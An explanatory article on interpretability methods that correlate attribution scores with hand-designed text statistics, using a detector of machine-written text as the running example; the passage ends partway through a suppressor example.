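# Correlating Attribution Scores with Hand-Designed Statistics to Find Which Features a Classifier Uses

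## What does it mean for a classifier to use a feature, and what is being compared?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Many classifiers are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples, so nobody writes down the rule the trained network follows or lists the input properties that affect its answer. One way to identify these properties after training is to start with ones that people already know how to measure. An analyst runs the classifier on many inputs, calculates how much each part of an input contributed to the answer, measures the known properties of the same inputs, and looks for properties that rise and fall with the contributions. This takes little computation, but it is much less obvious what the results imply about the classifier.

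In *Explaining Generalization of AI-Generated Text Detectors Through Linguistic Analysis*, Xia, Stańczak and Roth (2026) trained networks to label texts as written by a person or by a language model. They started from two existing language models and trained a separate detector for each of 168 combinations of text generator, prompting style and kind of text. The detectors were nearly perfect on texts like those they had trained on and substantially worse on others, which raises the question of which features they had learned to use. Sentence length is an obvious candidate, because machine-written text tends toward longer sentences of more uniform length, according to *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026).

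Testing the suspicion takes some vocabulary. Write the input as a list of $d$ numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. For a text, these numbers encode its tokens, the words and pieces of words that the network reads. From them the network computes an *output score* $f(x)$, here a single number that is high for texts it would label as machine-written; a threshold on the score gives the label. Between input and output lie the *hidden units*, each of which holds an intermediate number that varies from text to text. A *hand-designed statistic* is a number that people compute from an input by a formula they chose and understand. Mean sentence length is one:

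$$\bar{L} = N / N_s,$$

where $N$ is the number of words and $N_s$ the number of sentences, so that a text of 120 words in six sentences has a value of 20. Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, define 38 statistics of this sort, among them the standard deviation of sentence length and the type-token ratio (distinct words divided by all words).

Mean sentence length is not one of the inputs $x_1, \dots, x_d$. If the network computes anything like it, it does so internally, from the tokens. Pudasaini and colleagues build detectors whose only inputs are the statistics, so that an explanation method can score each statistic directly. This approach is not available for explaining an existing detector that reads raw text.

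### Attribution scores

An *attribution score* is the number an explanation method assigns to one part of an input for its share in a trained classifier's output. Researchers have proposed dozens of these methods, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) sorts them by their assumptions. Five of them recur in work that correlates attribution scores with statistics. Below, $\phi_i$ is the score of input value $x_i$.

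The *gradient* is the slope of the output with respect to one input number:

$$\phi_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

The gradient with respect to $x_i$ measures how fast the output would change under a tiny change in $x_i$, which can differ a lot from how much $x_i$ has contributed. Some authors take its absolute value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although the whole output of 1 is due to $x$.

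*Gradient times input* multiplies the slope by the value:

$$\phi_i = x_i \, \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs, this is the weight times the value, which practitioners have long inspected by hand. In a network whose output curves in some places and is flat in others, it is only an approximation, and it is again zero in the example above.

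*Integrated gradients*, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose instead, needs a baseline input $x'$ that stands for the absence of information: a black image, say, or for text a set of all-zero token vectors. The method averages the gradient along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies by the distance travelled:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i} \, d\alpha.$$

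For the same function with baseline 0 and input 2, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. The average slope is one half and the distance is 2, so the score is 1, which correctly matches the change in the function's output.

*Layer-wise relevance propagation* works backwards through the network. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, set the relevance of the output unit equal to $f(x)$ and then divide each unit's relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed:

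$$R_i = \sum_k \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}} \, R_k,$$

where $a_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $w_{ik}$ the weight of its connection to unit $k$ in the next layer. Suppose a unit with relevance 6 receives contributions of 3 and −1. They add up to 2, so the two feeding units inherit 9 and −3. A positive score at the input layer means evidence for the class, a negative one evidence against it. Since the denominator can come close to zero, a common variant adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to it.

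*Shapley-value scores* come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Lundberg and Lee brought them together with several other explanation methods under the name SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017). Let $v(S)$ be the output when the classifier has only the features in the set $S$. In practice this usually means that the other features take values from reference data and the analyst averages the results. Then

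$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq \{1,\dots,d\} \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!} \,\big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big].$$

The bracket is what feature $i$ adds to the features already present, and the weights average this over every order in which the features could arrive. An exact calculation needs all $2^d$ sets, which Sarpong and Commey call generally infeasible beyond about 20 features, so for most inputs software samples the sets. (Decision trees are an exception.)

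Integrated gradients and SHAP share a *sum property*: the scores of one input add up to its output minus a reference value.

$$\sum_{i=1}^d \phi_i = f(x) - f_{\text{ref}}$$

For integrated gradients, $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the output at the baseline, $f(x')$. Along the line from $x'$ to $x$, the slope of the output is the sum of the terms inside the integrals, so by the fundamental theorem of calculus the scores add up to the total change in output. For SHAP, $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the output with no features present, $v(\emptyset)$. In any order of arrival, the successive gains add up to $f(x) - v(\emptyset)$, so the gains averaged over orders do too. Layer-wise relevance propagation is designed so that the scores sum to $f(x)$ itself, but in practice the sum is somewhat off because $\epsilon$ and the constant terms in a network's layers absorb part of the relevance. The plain gradient has no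 such property, and gradient times input has it only for linear models. For example, with $f = x_1 x_2$ at the point $(1,1)$, gradient times input gives each feature a score of 1, for a total of 2, but the output is 1.

The sum property fixes the total but not how it is divided among the features. For that same product, Sarpong and Commey show that integrated gradients gives one half to each feature from the baseline $(0,0)$, and everything to $x_2$ from the baseline $(1,0)$. Both attributions are correct, but they compare the input with different baselines.

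Because of this property, if the reference value is the same for every text, the scores in a text sum to the output score minus a constant. The correlation between that sum and sentence length is therefore the same as the correlation between the output score and sentence length. Attribution can add information only through how the scores are distributed over the text.

### From a heat map to a named property

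Bach and colleagues display their scores as a heat map, an image in which each pixel's colour represents its score. They propose using it to check a decision and to direct further analysis to regions of interest. Text can be displayed the same way, with coloured words. A heat map shows where the scores are high, but the analyst still has to guess which property of those places made them high. For example, if our detector's heat maps are brightest on full stops and the words just after them, that pattern would fit equally well with a detector that relies on sentence length, counts punctuation or responds to stock opening words.

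*A Systematic Analysis of Linguistic Features in AI-Generated English Text Detection* (El Attar, Dönmez and colleagues, 2026) adds that non-experts often find explanations of black-box detectors hard to interpret, and that these explanations typically cover one example at a time. Nobody can generalise reliably by looking through ten thousand heat maps. A statistic, by contrast, has a name and a formula, and can be computed for every text.

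The analyst computes the statistic for each text and correlates it, across texts, with a number from the classifier. If that number summarises the attribution scores, the result is an *attribution–statistic correlation*. If it is the activity of a hidden unit, the result is a *unit–statistic correlation*, and if it is the output score, an *output–statistic correlation*. Using many statistics gives a list of correlations, called a *correlation profile*. Xia and colleagues instead correlated the detectors' accuracy on new texts with the shift in each of 80 linguistic statistics between training and test texts. Some correlations exceeded 0.7 in particular set-ups, but no statistic explained all cases. These correlations are evidence about when detectors fail, and only indirectly about what they respond to.

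Agarwal, Hay and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable AI for ML jet taggers using expert variables*, scored hand-designed statistics directly instead of correlating them with attribution scores. Their networks classified jets, the sprays of particles that collisions produce. They fed the statistics, which physicists call expert variables, into the networks' last layers alongside the processed raw measurements, then used relevance propagation to score each variable. These scores are easy to read, but they describe the enlarged network, and the original may work differently.

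### Informative, encoded, used

"The detector relies on sentence length" can mean three different things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

A statistic is *informative* if it is statistically associated with the true class, which one can check without a classifier. In one of the collections that Pudasaini and colleagues analysed, the standard deviation of sentence length averages 14.7 words in human texts and 8.6 in machine texts. In another, the averages are 8.9 and 7.9, a far weaker cue. The difference in type-token ratio changes direction, with machine texts averaging higher than human texts in the first collection (0.590 against 0.555) and lower in the second (0.608 against 0.626). Whether a statistic is informative therefore depends on the body of data. El Attar and colleagues, with 284 statistics and 30 language models, found that most proposed signs of machine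 authorship depend on context in this way, with measures of lexical richness as the exception.

A statistic is *encoded* if it can be read off the classifier's internal activity. The usual test is a probe, a small second classifier trained to predict the statistic from the first one's hidden units. If the probe succeeds, the information is present, but the first classifier may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions information left over from earlier processing that later layers never access, and Belinkov's review *Probing Classifiers* (2021) quotes a warning that a complex probe may infer features the network does not use.

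A classifier *uses* a statistic if changing that statistic, with other properties held fixed as far as possible, changes the classifier's output. A correlation across unchanged texts does not establish this. Neither does a high attribution score, because most attribution methods measure causal effects only under assumptions that authors rarely state, as Sarpong and Commey stress.

An experiment in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) shows the difference between a feature that can be decoded from a network's activity, one that is associated with the label, and one that the network uses. They trained a small recurrent network on pairs of strings made of the letters a and b, where the correct label was "entailed" if both strings began with the same letter. They then inserted the letter c after the first position. In one scheme, c went into a random half of the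 strings, so it was uninformative and the network had no reason to use it. A probe could still tell from the hidden activity whether a string contained a c, considerably better than chance. In another scheme, c went into both strings whenever the label was "entailed", which made it perfectly informative, and the probe detected it again. But comparing first letters and looking for a c give the same answer on every training example, so neither the probe's success nor the association with the label can show whether the network used c. To find out, one would have to insert c into both strings of pairs whose first letters differ and see whether the output changes.

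The same researchers found the effect in ordinary English. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help. Probes still recovered tense from the networks' sentence representations with 78 to 83% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was about the same for networks trained on an equal number of unfiltered pairs. Much of this accuracy came from the pretrained word vectors that the networks started with. With random starting vectors, it fell to between 61 and 63%, still above chance.

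An informative statistic can also add next to nothing to a classifier that has better evidence. In *Interpretable Predictability-Based AI Text Detection*, Skurla, Macko and Simko (2026) gave a detector 26 stylistic statistics and saw small improvements. Once the detector also had features that measure how predictable the text is to a language model, the statistics contributed no more than the variation between training runs. Conversely, a good classifier may use an uninformative feature, called a *suppressor*, to cancel noise in an informative one, as Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature salience*.

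Machine-written text also tends to avoid contractions, so suppose a detector responds only to contractions. In a collection where the machine texts have longer sentences too, its output will correlate with sentence length, possibly strongly, but rewriting a text into shorter sentences without touching the contractions will not change the output. This test is harder to interpret for a real detector, because splitting a long sentence also adds a full stop and a capital letter and often removes a conjunction. If the output changes, any of these edits could be the cause instead of sentence length.

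## How is a correlation profile computed?

Suppose an analyst wants to know which of several dozen text statistics vary with the attribution scores from a detector of machine-written text. The procedure has seven steps.

1. Choose $n$ inputs that the classifier did not see in training.
2. Compute every hand-designed statistic for each input. Write $s_i$ for the value of one statistic on input $i$.
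3. Compute attribution scores for the same inputs, always for the same output of the classifier. Write $\phi_{ij}$ for the score of part $j$ of input $i$.
4. Reduce the scores of each input to one number $A_i$, for example by adding up the scores of all tokens in the first sentence.
5. Correlate $A_1, \dots, A_n$ with $s_1, \dots, s_n$.
6. Repeat step 5 for every statistic. The list of results is the correlation profile of $A$.
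7. Compare the profile with that of another part of the text, another class or another network, or cluster many profiles by similarity.

For a unit–statistic or output–statistic profile, the analyst skips steps 3 and 4 and uses the hidden unit's activity or the output score as $A_i$. Most of the steps involve a choice that can change the correlations, sometimes from strong to zero.

### Inputs and statistics

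A classifier can treat the examples it trained on differently from new ones. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this for reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers by how much people would prefer them. They trained the same model on 25 random subsets of the data, so each pair of answers was in the training data for 20 runs and absent from the other five. They then used properties of each pair to predict how reliably the model picked the answer people had preferred. The strength of the human preference was a dominant predictor for pairs in the training data and a much weaker one for unseen pairs. An analyst who used only training inputs would have found a relationship that mostly does not hold for unseen inputs.

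Sometimes related inputs need to be held out together. Allouche, Asael and colleagues (2025), in *How Does a Deep Neural Network Look at Lexical Stress in English Words?*, trained networks to classify recordings of two-syllable words by which syllable carries the stress. They kept all recordings of a word on the same side of the split, because a network trained on some recordings of a word could classify the others correctly by recognising the word.

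Raw counts, such as the number of commas, grow with the length of the text, so they correlate with anything that length correlates with. Skurla and colleagues reduce this effect by dividing their frequency-based statistics by the number of tokens or sentences. Differences between groups of inputs, such as texts from different authors or websites, can also distort the correlations. Li, Dong and Vesal (2026), in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?*, related 88 acoustic statistics to the pain that speakers reported during an experiment with near-freezing water. Some people always speak loudly, in pain or not, so the researchers subtracted each speaker's own average, which left only the changes within a speaker.

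### From a map to one number

Attribution methods usually produce more scores than an analyst needs, such as one for each number in a token's vector or three for each pixel of a colour image. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) found no consensus on how to combine the three pixel scores, so it tried ten rules and reported the best one for each explanation method. It could identify the best rule because the images were synthetic and the researchers knew which objects mattered for each answer. Nobody knows which features matter to a real detector, and an analyst who tries ten rules and keeps the highest correlation is in effect reporting only the best of ten tests.

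Whether to keep the sign when summing scores depends on the question. If two tokens score 3 and −3, their signed sum is 0 and their absolute sum is 6. Signed sums are suited to testing whether longer sentences push the detector towards "machine". Absolute sums measure how strongly the detector responds in either direction, but each additional token can only increase them. They therefore tend to grow with text length and correlate with any statistic tied to it, almost regardless of what the detector does. Dividing by the number of tokens removes much of this length effect.

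A feature can also have a large effect without a clear direction. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) tested this on an artificial function whose features had known roles, ranking the features by mean absolute SHAP value and fitting a linear model to find their direction. The fit recovered the signs of the linear features without error, but many of the features that ranked high by size had no clear direction. It therefore makes sense to report both size and direction. Verhoeven and colleagues use the mean absolute SHAP value for the size of a feature's effect and the correlation between SHAP value and feature value for its direction.

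Another option is the share of the total score that falls in one region. Allouche and colleagues found that in their best network, 43% of the relevance fell on the stressed vowel, 14% on the unstressed vowel, and the rest outside the vowels. They also confirmed that stressed vowels lasted longer in their recordings, so part of the gap may reflect the larger number of pixels. Shares work poorly with signed scores, because the total can be close to zero.

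Step 3 specifies the same output for every input. Many analyses, including the CLEVR-XAI evaluation, instead explain whichever class the classifier predicted, which is harmless when inspecting one input at a time. But in a two-class detector, a token that counts towards "machine" would then get a positive score in texts the detector labels "machine" and a negative one in texts it labels "human". This change of sign can hide a real correlation or create a false one.

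### Why the full sum only repeats the output

Because of the sum property, the sum of an input's signed integrated-gradient or SHAP scores differs from its output only by a constant if the reference value is fixed, so $r(A, s) = r(f, s)$ for every statistic $s$. Rank correlations are also equal, because adding a constant doesn't change the order of the inputs. The analyst can therefore get the same correlations by running the detector once on each text, without computing attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues say that integrated gradients takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per input, which means at least 100,000 for 5,000 texts.

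The equality fails for absolute scores. It can also fail when the baseline differs between inputs. For example, if the baseline is a row of blank tokens as long as the text, the reference value may vary with the text's length. Averaging over many baselines does not break the equality if every input gets the same ones.

Attributions add information once the analyst splits them by feature or region. Let $A^R_i$ be the sum of the scores in region $R$ of input $i$, and let the regions together cover the whole input. Then

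$$r(f, s) = \sum_R \frac{\sigma_R}{\sigma_f} \, r(A^R, s),$$

where $\sigma_R$ and $\sigma_f$ are the standard deviations of $A^R$ and of the output. Take three texts on which a statistic equals 1, 2 and 3. Their first sentences have total scores of 1, 2 and 3, and the remaining text has 3, 1 and 2. The full sums are 4, 3 and 5, which correlate with the statistic at 0.5. The first sentences correlate with it at 1 and the remaining text at −0.5. All three standard deviations happen to be equal, so the weights are 1 and the two regional correlations add up to 0.5. From the output alone, one would see a moderate correlation and miss that two parts of the text pull in opposite directions.

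### Integrated gradient correlation

Lelièvre and Chen (2024), in *Integrated Gradient Correlation*, build this decomposition into the attribution itself. For part $j$ of the input they define

$$h_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\phi_{ij}\,(y_i - \mu_y)\big]}{\sigma_f \, \sigma_y},$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the integrated gradient, $y_i$ is the true value that the network should predict for input $i$, and $\mu_y$ and $\sigma_y$ are its mean and standard deviation. An ordinary correlation would divide by the standard deviation of $\phi_{ij}$. Dividing by that of the output means that a part with tiny scores gets a tiny $h_j$, even if those scores follow $y$ perfectly. It also makes the values additive: the $h_j$ in a region sum to the value of the region, and all of them together sum to the correlation between the network's predictions and the truth.

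That total is a measure of accuracy, not of the network's relation to an arbitrary statistic. The algebra still holds if one replaces $y$ with some other statistic $s$, in which case the total is the output–statistic correlation. (In the three-text example, the values are 1 and −0.5.)

In their main application, Lelièvre and Chen trained a network to predict a hand-designed statistic, the contrast of an image, from a brain scan of a person looking at the image. They computed contrast as the standard deviation of the image's brightness. The network's predictions correlated with the true contrast at 0.56. The first area of the visual cortex, V1, had strongly positive values, while the neighbouring areas V2 and V3 had negative ones. Lelièvre and Chen suggest that the network uses V2 and V3 to correct an overestimate from V1, which is plausible, though they did not test it by removing either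 area. In a second network, which recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, some of the highest values were in places without ink, such as the centre of a 0.

The method requires each part of the input to have the same meaning in every input. This is true of brain areas and roughly true of centred digits, but not of photographs, where a cat can be anywhere, or of texts, where the seventeenth token has no fixed role. For our detector, the analyst would first have to sum the scores over parts with a fixed role, such as all full stops or the first sentence.

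### Across inputs or within one input

Some statistics, such as loudness, have a value at every moment or position. The analyst can correlate attribution scores with such a statistic across the positions of a single input, then average the correlations over inputs. Allouche and colleagues did this for the formants, the resonances of the vocal tract that give a vowel its quality. For each recording, they mapped where each formant's energy lay and correlated that map, pixel by pixel, with the relevance map of the stressed vowel. The average correlation was 0.366 for the first formant, 0.154 for the second, 0.048 for the third, and 0.305 for the three maps combined.

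An analyst can correlate scores with a feature across positions, to measure whether high scores lie where the feature is, or across inputs, to measure whether scores are higher in inputs that have more of it. The two results can differ. If a detector put the same total score on full stops in every text and nothing elsewhere, the scores would closely match a map of the full stops within each text, but the total would not vary with sentence length or anything else across texts. Mean sentence length has only one value per text, so the analyst has to correlate it across inputs.

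Correlations across positions are often above zero even for parts of the input that should not matter. *How Do Instructions Shape Speech?* (2026) measured how a speech generator's attention to each word of a written style instruction correlated over time with the energy of the speech it produced. The correlation averaged 0.28 for words describing style, but it still averaged 0.09 for function words, which carry little meaning of their own. Comparing 0.28 with 0.09 is therefore more informative than comparing it with zero.

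### Pearson or Spearman

The usual coefficient is Pearson's:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})(A_i - \bar{A})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (s_i - \bar{s})^2 \, \sum_i (A_i - \bar{A})^2}}.$$

Take five texts with statistic 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and attribution 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 1.5. The means are 3 and 0.5. The deviations are −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 for the statistic and −0.4, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 1.0 for the attribution. Their products add up to 3.0, and their squares add up to 10 and 1.3, so

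$$r = \frac{3.0}{\sqrt{10 \times 1.3}} \approx 0.83.$$

Spearman's coefficient applies the same formula to ranks. Both lists rank the texts 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so the coefficient is 1. Pearson's coefficient is lower because the fifth text lies far above the straight line through the other four. When the two coefficients differ like this, the analyst should plot the data, since the cause could be one odd text or a relationship that steepens.

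Spearman's coefficient also has the practical advantage of being the same whether a detector's output is a probability or the unbounded score from which the network computes that probability. Converting one to the other changes Pearson's coefficient but preserves the ranks that Spearman's uses. Cecil and Sugden (2023) used rank correlations to compare network outputs with genetic statistics in *On convolutional neural networks for selection inference*.

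Some analyses use a dot product, which multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. *Post-hoc Disentanglement of Textual and Acoustic Features in Pre-trained Speech Encoders* (2024) uses it to compare attribution scores with pitch and intensity. For the five texts, the dot product is 10.5. Adding 1 to every attribution raises it to 25.5 but leaves both correlations unchanged. The dot product also depends on the scale of each list, so it is hard to compare between statistics on different scales unless the analyst standardises the lists first.

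Neither coefficient detects a U-shaped relationship. If a statistic takes the values −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 and the attribution is 2, −1, −2, −1, 2, both coefficients are zero, although the statistic completely determines the attribution. *An Interpretable Linguistically-Grounded Analysis of Scene Saliency in Movie Screenplays* (2026) correlates each feature's values with its SHAP values and interprets absolute correlations above 0.85 as a strong linear effect and lower ones as an effect that is nonlinear or depends on context. But a low correlation alone does not show whether the effect is curved or depends on other features.

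### Pooling the classes

Suppose three human texts have mean sentence lengths of 14, 16 and 18 words and attribution totals for the first sentence of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.2. Three machine texts have mean lengths of 22, 24 and 26 words and totals of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.8. The correlation between mean sentence length and attribution total is zero within each class but 0.91 over all six texts, entirely because the machine texts have both longer sentences and higher totals. Any property that differs between the classes would produce the same pattern, whether or not the detector responds to it.

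The profile is therefore worth computing three times: for all texts, for human texts only and for machine texts only. Cecil and Sugden likewise averaged their SHAP maps separately for each class. The drawback of splitting is that each class contains fewer texts and usually a narrower range of the statistic, which tends to lower the correlation. Partial correlation, which removes the linear effect of another variable, extends the idea from classes to other statistics.

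### Significance and size

The usual test asks how often a correlation at least this far from zero would arise if the true correlation were zero. It uses

$$t = r \sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}},$$

and for large $n$ a result passes at the 5% level if $t$ is above 1.96 or below −1.96. With 5,000 inputs, a correlation of 0.03 gives $t = 2.12$ and passes. With 20 inputs, a correlation of 0.4 gives $t = 1.85$ and fails. A p-value thus depends heavily on how many texts the analyst happened to collect.

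The squared correlation avoids this problem because it measures the proportion of the variance in one quantity that a straight-line function of the other accounts for. It is 0.09% for a correlation of 0.03 and 16% for a correlation of 0.4. The correlation of 0.03 may well reflect a real association, but it would barely help explain what the detector does.

The test also assumes that the observations are independent. Neighbouring pixels resemble each other, as do recordings of the same speaker, and this dependence makes p-values too small. Allouche and colleagues reported an average correlation of 0.048 for the third formant, with an average p-value of 0.02.

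A profile involves many tests. In *Interpreting generative adversarial networks to infer natural selection from genetic data*, Riley, Mathieson and Mathieson (2024) correlated 128 hidden units with 61 statistics, for a total of 7,808 correlations. If all the true correlations were zero, we would expect about 390 of them to pass a 5% test by chance.

One standard correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0000064 here. Another, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, is less strict. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one no larger than $0.05\,k/m$, where $k$ is its position in the list, and accepts that result and all those before it. This is meant to keep the expected proportion of false findings among accepted results below 5%.

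Correcting for multiple comparisons removes chance correlations but not trivial ones. With 5,000 inputs, every correlation above about 0.064 passes even Bonferroni's threshold, although a correlation of that size accounts for only 0.4% of the variance. Li and colleagues therefore kept an acoustic statistic only if it passed the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure and its standardised coefficient was at least 0.10 in absolute value. Of the 88 statistics, 34 met both conditions.

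Correlations can be statistically significant even when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) fed 300 film-review sentences to a language model with random weights and correlated summaries of its activity with whether each review was positive. Several correlations were significant at the 5% level without correction for multiple testing. A standard correction would probably remove these, but the paper warns of harder cases in which an effect is large compared with chance but no larger than in a randomised network. It recommends running the same analysis on a copy of the network with random weights and reporting how much larger the effect is in the trained network.

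### Comparing and clustering profiles

When statistics overlap, their entries in a profile are not separate findings. For example, mean sentence length and the number of full stops per hundred words will have correlations of nearly equal size and opposite sign with any other variable. It helps to correlate the statistics with each other first and treat strongly correlated ones as a group.

With many hidden units, the analyst can group the profiles instead of reading them one by one. Agglomerative clustering, which Riley and colleagues used, starts with every unit in its own group and repeatedly merges the two most similar groups. If the similarity measure compares signed correlations, two units with opposite profiles will be placed far apart, even though they may carry the same information, since the next layer's weights can reverse the sign.

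Averaging over units hides even more. *Spatiotemporal Convolutions on EEG signal* (2026) correlated the activity of individual filters in networks that classify brain waves with the strength of the signal in different frequency bands. The mean correlation was close to zero for every network because positive and negative values cancelled. The spread was more informative, with standard deviations of 0.16 to 0.20 on one data set and 0.24 to 0.27 on the other. On the data set with the smaller spread, the networks distributed information from only three electrodes over 40 filters, so each filter correlated only weakly with any band. The band strengths could still be reconstructed from all the filters together, which one-to-one correlations would not have revealed.

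## What does a high or low correlation imply about the classifier?

One way to find out what a correlation implies is to take a classifier whose rule the analyst already knows and see whether its correlation profile leads back to the rule. The simplest rule is a weighted sum. Suppose a detector of machine-written text takes hand-designed statistics $s = (s_1, \dots, s_p)$ as its inputs and computes

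$$f = w \cdot s = \sum_k w_k s_k.$$

Raising $s_j$ by one unit, with the other statistics fixed, changes the output by $w_j$. The detector therefore uses $s_j$ if and only if $w_j$ is not zero.

Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the statistics over the texts, so that $\Sigma_{jk}$ is the covariance of $s_j$ and $s_k$ and $\Sigma_{jj}$ is the variance of $s_j$. The covariance of $s_j$ with a sum is the sum of its covariances with the terms, so $\mathrm{Cov}(s_j, f) = \sum_k \Sigma_{jk} w_k$, which is the $j$-th entry of $\Sigma w$. The variance of the output is $w^\top \Sigma w$. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives

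$$r(s_j, f) = \frac{(\Sigma w)_j}{\sqrt{\Sigma_{jj}\; w^\top \Sigma w}}.$$

The numerator has two parts:

$$(\Sigma w)_j = w_j \Sigma_{jj} + \sum_{k \neq j} w_k \Sigma_{jk}.$$

The first part is the statistic's own effect on the output. The second part comes from other statistics that the detector uses and that $s_j$ varies with. The correlation depends only on the sum of the two parts, so it can be high even if $s_j$ has no effect of its own, and it can be zero if both parts are large but cancel.

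### An unused statistic that outranks a used one

Take three statistics, each standardised to mean 0 and variance 1: mean sentence length $s_1$, commas per sentence $s_2$ and type-token ratio $s_3$. Suppose that the first two correlate at 0.9, since long sentences tend to have more commas, and that the third is independent of both. The detector computes $f = s_1 + 0.3\,s_3$ and ignores commas. Then

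$$\Sigma w = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 & 0 \\ 0.9 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.9 \\ 0.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad w^\top \Sigma w = 1.09.$$

Dividing by $\sqrt{1.09} \approx 1.044$ gives correlations of 0.96, 0.86 and 0.29 between the output and the statistics. The unused comma count correlates far more strongly with the output than the type-token ratio, which the detector does use.

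More texts would not help, because these are the exact values that a larger sample would approach. The problem also occurs when the correlation between $s_1$ and $s_2$ is below 0.9. If they correlate at $\rho$, the output correlation of $s_2$ is $\rho/1.044$ and that of $s_3$ is $0.3/1.044$, so the unused $s_2$ has a higher output correlation than $s_3$ whenever $\rho$ is above 0.3. The squared correlations are not shares of the output. They are 92%, 74% and 8%, which add up to 174% because the first two count mostly the same variation.

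Measures that remove a feature have the opposite problem, because they can understate a feature the classifier uses when another statistic is redundant with it. *Leave-one-out importance* is the loss in accuracy when an analyst drops a feature and refits the model. For a linear model, *Feature Importance* (2023) gives it as the squared weight times the part of the feature's variance that the other features don't explain. In the example, this is $1 \times (1 - 0.9^2) = 0.19$ for sentence length, 0 for commas and 0.09 for type-token ratio. The zero for commas is correct, but sentence length scores only about twice as high as type-token ratio, although its squared weight is eleven times as large. If $\rho$ approached 1, the importance of sentence length would fall to zero, because a refitted model could use commas instead.

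*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that no ranking of collinear features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Part of the instability comes from the sum property. If the scores of $m$ features have a fixed total, an increase in one must be offset by a decrease among the others. Assuming equal variances, this multiplies the variance of the difference between two scores by $m/(m-1)$, compared with scores that vary independently. For two redundant statistics, this variance doubles, so their order is especially unreliable.

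### Correlating a statistic with its own attribution score

Attribution scores for the same detector separate used from unused statistics, but the correlation is the wrong number to take from them. Suppose the analyst computes SHAP scores with independent reference values, meaning that the software fills in absent features from reference data without regard to the features that are present. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call these scores interventional. For a linear model they are

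$$\phi_j = w_j (s_j - \mu_j),$$

where $\mu_j$ is the mean of $s_j$. Each score depends only on its own statistic. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves this for independent features, and with this way of filling in absent features it also holds for correlated ones.

The score is a linear function of the statistic, so their correlation is exactly 1 if the weight is positive and −1 if it is negative. Weights of 1, 0.3 and 0.0001 all give the same correlation. Only the spread of the scores shows the size of the effect, and here it is 1 for sentence length and 0.3 for type-token ratio. The score for commas is zero on every text, so its correlation with any statistic is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero.

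The answer changes if the software computes *conditional* SHAP scores, filling in absent features with the values expected given the present ones. For normally distributed statistics, knowing $s_2$ alone moves the expected output from 0 to $0.9\,s_2$, because the comma count predicts sentence length. Learning $s_2$ after $s_1$ does not change the expected output. Averaged over both orders, the comma count receives $0.45\,s_2$, more than type-token ratio gets. This score also correlates at exactly 1 with the comma count, which the detector ignores.

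| Statistic | Weight | Correlation with output | Correlation with own interventional score | Spread of interventional score | Spread of conditional score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length $s_1$ | 1 | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0.63 |
| Commas $s_2$ | 0 | 0.86 | undefined | 0 | 0.45 |
| Type-token ratio $s_3$ | 0.3 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes a similar case, in which an unused feature gets as high a conditional score as the used feature it correlates with. Chen and colleagues used health data on 25,535 people and trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, so its interventional score was zero, but its conditional score was nonzero because it correlates with the inputs.

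For a detector that reads tokens, the analyst has to correlate a sum of token scores with each statistic in turn, so a statistic the detector doesn't use can again correlate with the scores because it correlates with one the detector does use. Even if the analyst happened to find a region whose total score was exactly $\phi_1$, that total would still correlate at 0.9 with the number of commas.

### Suppressors

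A detector can also depend heavily on a statistic that has no correlation with its output. Let $y$ be 1 for machine texts and −1 for human texts, in equal numbers. Machine texts have longer sentences, but so do legal texts, and legal texts also have longer words. Both classes contain the same share of legal texts. Write $d$ for how legal a text is, with mean 0, and choose units so that

$$x_1 = y + d \ \text{ (sentence length)}, \qquad x_2 = d \ \text{ (word length)}.$$

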